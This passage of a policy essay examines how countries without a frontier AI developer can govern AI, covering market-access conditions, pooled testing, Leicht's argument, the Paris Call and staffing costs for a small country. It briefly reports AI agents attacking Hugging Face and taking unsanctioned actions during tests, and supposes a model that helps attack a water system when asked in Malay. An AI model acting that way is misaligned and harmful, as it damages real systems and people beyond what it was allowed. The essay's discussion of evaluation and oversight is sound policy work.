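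A more serious problem is that an AI evaluator may share the faults of the model it examines. Researchers found in 2024 that language models tend to favour their own writing when they grade summaries. A model that hides a dangerous ability might also miss the same behaviour in a closely related model. Using tools from at least two rival developers would reduce this risk. Officials could also measure how much the tools miss by planting, for example, 50 known failures in test records and counting how many the tools find. If the tools found 45, officials could expect them to miss at least one real failure in ten, and probably more, since real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

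## What can countries without a frontier developer do?

A regulator in Oslo or Canberra could have a good law, well-paid staff and secure computers, and still find that the model, its engineers and its logs are all in California. It has more control over who sells models in its own country, which ones the government buys, and how local companies use them.

### Conditions a country can set

Countries without a frontier developer have the most influence through control of access to their markets. They can forbid the sale of a frontier model unless its developer appoints a local representative, supplies test results and reports incidents. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wants companies to accept a set of safety principles before they can enter a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants sales to be conditional on a right to cut off a model in an emergency, according to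 allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A developer would be reluctant to leave the EU, which has about 450 million people, but would lose little by leaving Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy models, and several governments using the same contract terms would have more influence than one. They could insist on test results, advance notice of updates and Mottley's right to cut a model off.

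A government can more easily enforce duties on the companies that use a model, because they are within its jurisdiction. It can make hospitals, banks and power companies log what a model does, report failures and keep a way of working without it. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June showed why they need a fallback. State secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed in a written answer to the Dutch parliament that Dutch users had lost access purely because of an American decision, with no European say or right of appeal.

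Incident reports from users, such as hospitals, are useful for learning what went wrong, but usually only the developer can explain why. The national office that receives a report therefore needs to be able to pass it to a regulator, such as the EU AI Office, that can question the developer.

A country can also accept another country's tests. Since 2024 Britain's medicines agency has had a faster route for drugs that certain foreign regulators have already approved. Chemical safety offers a better model for AI. Under a 1981 OECD agreement, member countries accept one another's laboratory tests if the laboratory followed agreed methods, but each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. Governments could share the cost of testing AI models this way without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

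However, AI evaluators have not agreed on test methods as detailed as those for chemicals. Other countries also currently have few test results to recognise, because CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office publish few or none.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies build their models. Leicht wrote it in early 2026, before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act against model developers. He thinks a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can enlist the US administration's help, and that a government that fears American retaliation will probably give way. Europe's privacy law spread around the world partly because officials settled it before politicians paid much attention, but governments now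 watch AI too closely for that to work again.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as a European import and uses up bargaining power that a country needs for its own interests. He wants governments to prepare for criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, fund defensive technology and plan for income moving from local workers to American AI companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can even lead in adapting AI to their governments and economies.

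Some later events in 2026 support him. Britain has a far stronger testing institute than most countries, but it still had trouble getting early access to models once the White House wanted to review them first.

But rules on deployment can't prevent every harm from a foreign model. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, not because a customer had misused them. They could just as easily have attacked a hospital in a country where nobody used OpenAI's products. Better defences would help, as Leicht says, but hospitals would also be safer if developers contained their tests properly.

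Commentators also disagree about how weak these countries are. Leicht accepts that those with an important place in the chip supply chain have leverage, but he thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". Forethought, a research organisation, wants these countries to preserve as much economic and military leverage as they can, and to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. Leicht has since told the interviewer Tom Reed that allied democracies should build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is roughly 1,500 times as much per year as IFP's larger budget for CAISI.

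### Does Europe's code protect everyone?

The best reply to Leicht is Iradukunda's 2025 argument, which Schwab and colleagues cite, that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice apply to the model itself. A company that trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons would have to pay extra to make a less safe version for Canada or Brazil, so users everywhere would get the version that Europe required.

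Christoph argues that companies can sell the same model everywhere but give the full risk assessment only to Europeans, because writing two sets of documents is cheap. Christoph says frontier models may be an exception, since reducing their risks may mean changing the model. Christoph and Iradukunda therefore disagree less than they seem to.

Whether one country's safety rules would protect people elsewhere seems to depend on the safety measure. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a company can fairly easily give different filters to different customers. It would be much harder to secure a model's weights, or contain a model during testing, in a way that protected only one country's residents. European rules on security and containment would therefore protect people everywhere, if companies obeyed them.

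Leicht concedes that the code's safety chapter puts the Act into practice very effectively. But he doubts that it adds enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort, or that the Commission would keep enforcing it once it became a real burden.

Researchers could test part of this cheaply by sending the same few hundred dangerous requests to a model from accounts in Paris and Toronto. If the model refused fewer of them in Toronto, some of the code's protection would not extend outside the EU. If it refused the same requests in both cities, the code might still not be the reason, because the company could be following SB 53 or its own policy.

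To separate those causes, researchers could study outside evaluation, which the code generally expects for the riskiest models but California's SB 53 does not require. Iradukunda's argument would look stronger if companies that signed the code began commissioning more outside evaluations, including for models they don't sell in Europe.

The most informative test of Leicht's argument would be for the Commission to order OpenAI or Anthropic to make an expensive change to how it contains models during tests. Leicht would be wrong on his most important point if the company made the change in its American laboratories, and right if the Commission backed down after a trade threat from Washington. The cases the Commission is reportedly preparing may provide an answer in 2027. For now, his argument is convincing for a small country acting alone, but less so for a market as large as the EU.

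### Pooled testing

Smaller countries could share the work of testing. The main forum for this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

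The Network helps its members agree on methods, but it has no power over developers. Members have also run tests together, including a 2025 exercise led by Singapore that tested two models in ten languages. Anyone could download those models, so the testers didn't need the developers' permission. For members to test an unreleased model together, the developer would have to give every participating institute access.

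Institutes can freely share published findings and most of their own test software, unless a test contains dangerous information. Unpublished results are harder to share, because an institute that tests a model by agreement has to respect the confidentiality terms it accepted. The EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities", but only under an arrangement that protects it adequately. UK AISI might not qualify, because it is not a regulator. Governments usually share classified results only with close allies.

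Countries could remove much of the difficulty by granting market access only to developers that agree to let named institutes share results with one another. They would still have to decide who acts on a bad result.

Suppose Singapore's institute discovers that an American model refuses to help attack a water system when asked in English, but helps when asked in Malay. The institute can tell the developer, warn Singapore's water agency and alert the rest of the Network, but neither it nor CAISI can order a repair. The AI Office could, if the model was on sale in Europe and the Office trusted Singapore's test or repeated it. The repair would probably protect Malay speakers outside Europe too, since the developer would have little reason to limit it to Europe. But Singapore would rely on officials in Brussels to treat a flaw in Malay as urgent.

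A joint regulator could act for all its members, as the EU's AI Office does for 27 countries. Creating one is hard without something like the EU already in place. Australia and New Zealand share a body that develops food standards, which each country enforces itself. But they spent more than a decade trying to set up a joint medicines regulator and gave up in 2014.

### What governments promised in Paris and Barbados

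On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The text stayed open to others, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

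In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing practices. A company could arguably keep that promise without changing anything. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories only recognise the value of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

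Two other promises matter more to countries without a frontier developer. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which small regulators could use. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The EU has such an authority, but Canada has no binding standard for frontier developers. The Call sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

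The Paris Call is less demanding than an earlier statement from September, in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They also wanted UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris Call, perhaps because it makes no test compulsory. Canada has separately proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which some campaigners want the EU to support.

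The UN's proposal is at an earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a global framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to take part. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His request is not binding, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing for it.

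### One country's choice

A country of 15 million people outside the EU might have good universities, a language few foreigners speak and no frontier developer. Its government could build a testing institute, open a small office that relies on foreign tests, or share a regional body with four neighbours.

Suppose each person costs $350,000 a year, IFP's American estimate, and testing every major release takes 40 evaluators, as in the earlier example. The country also needs two people to test models in its own language and four at home to handle incidents and legal work, whichever option it chooses. The small office would have two more to judge whether foreign tests are sound.

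| | Own institute | Small office | Regional body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 8 | 50 shared by five countries, plus 4 at home |
| Yearly staff cost to the country | $16.1 million | $2.8 million | $4.9 million |
| Access before release | Only if each developer agrees | None of its own | Also by agreement, but developers deal with one team instead of five |
| Likely time to set up | About two years | Months | Several years, because it needs a treaty |
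| Main weakness | Developers can refuse access | Foreign institutes can withhold results | Members may disagree about what to do |

Most governments of that size could afford even $16.1 million, so access to models matters more than cost. If ten national institutes each wanted three weeks with a model in the month before its release, the developer would have to support all ten at once. It would probably choose two or three, and would be unlikely to pick a new institute in a small market.

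Testing can also be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues report that across ten evaluation runs, UK AISI recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A less experienced institute could cause a serious incident.

The small office would test models in local languages, which foreign institutes are likely to neglect. Models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, as allAfrica notes, so the office's two language testers might find flaws that nobody in London or Brussels would look for. For most other risks, the office would need a written agreement to see results from UK AISI or the AI Office. Without one, it would have to rely on public reports and the developers' own claims.

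The country should probably open the small office now, while it negotiates the regional body. The office should have the legal status of a regulator and the power to order banks, hospitals and utilities to stop using a model. That status would help it qualify for confidential information from the EU. It could lend two more evaluators to UK AISI for about $700,000 a year, which would give Britain a reason to share its findings and train people for the regional body.

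A country with an unusually strong technical base might reasonably choose its own institute. Singapore, for example, already strongly emphasizes safety, standards and testing, according to Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026). For most EU members the choice is simpler, because the AI Office is already their regional body. Denmark needs a few people who can test models in Danish, question the AI Office about its findings and make sure Danish hospitals and banks act on them.
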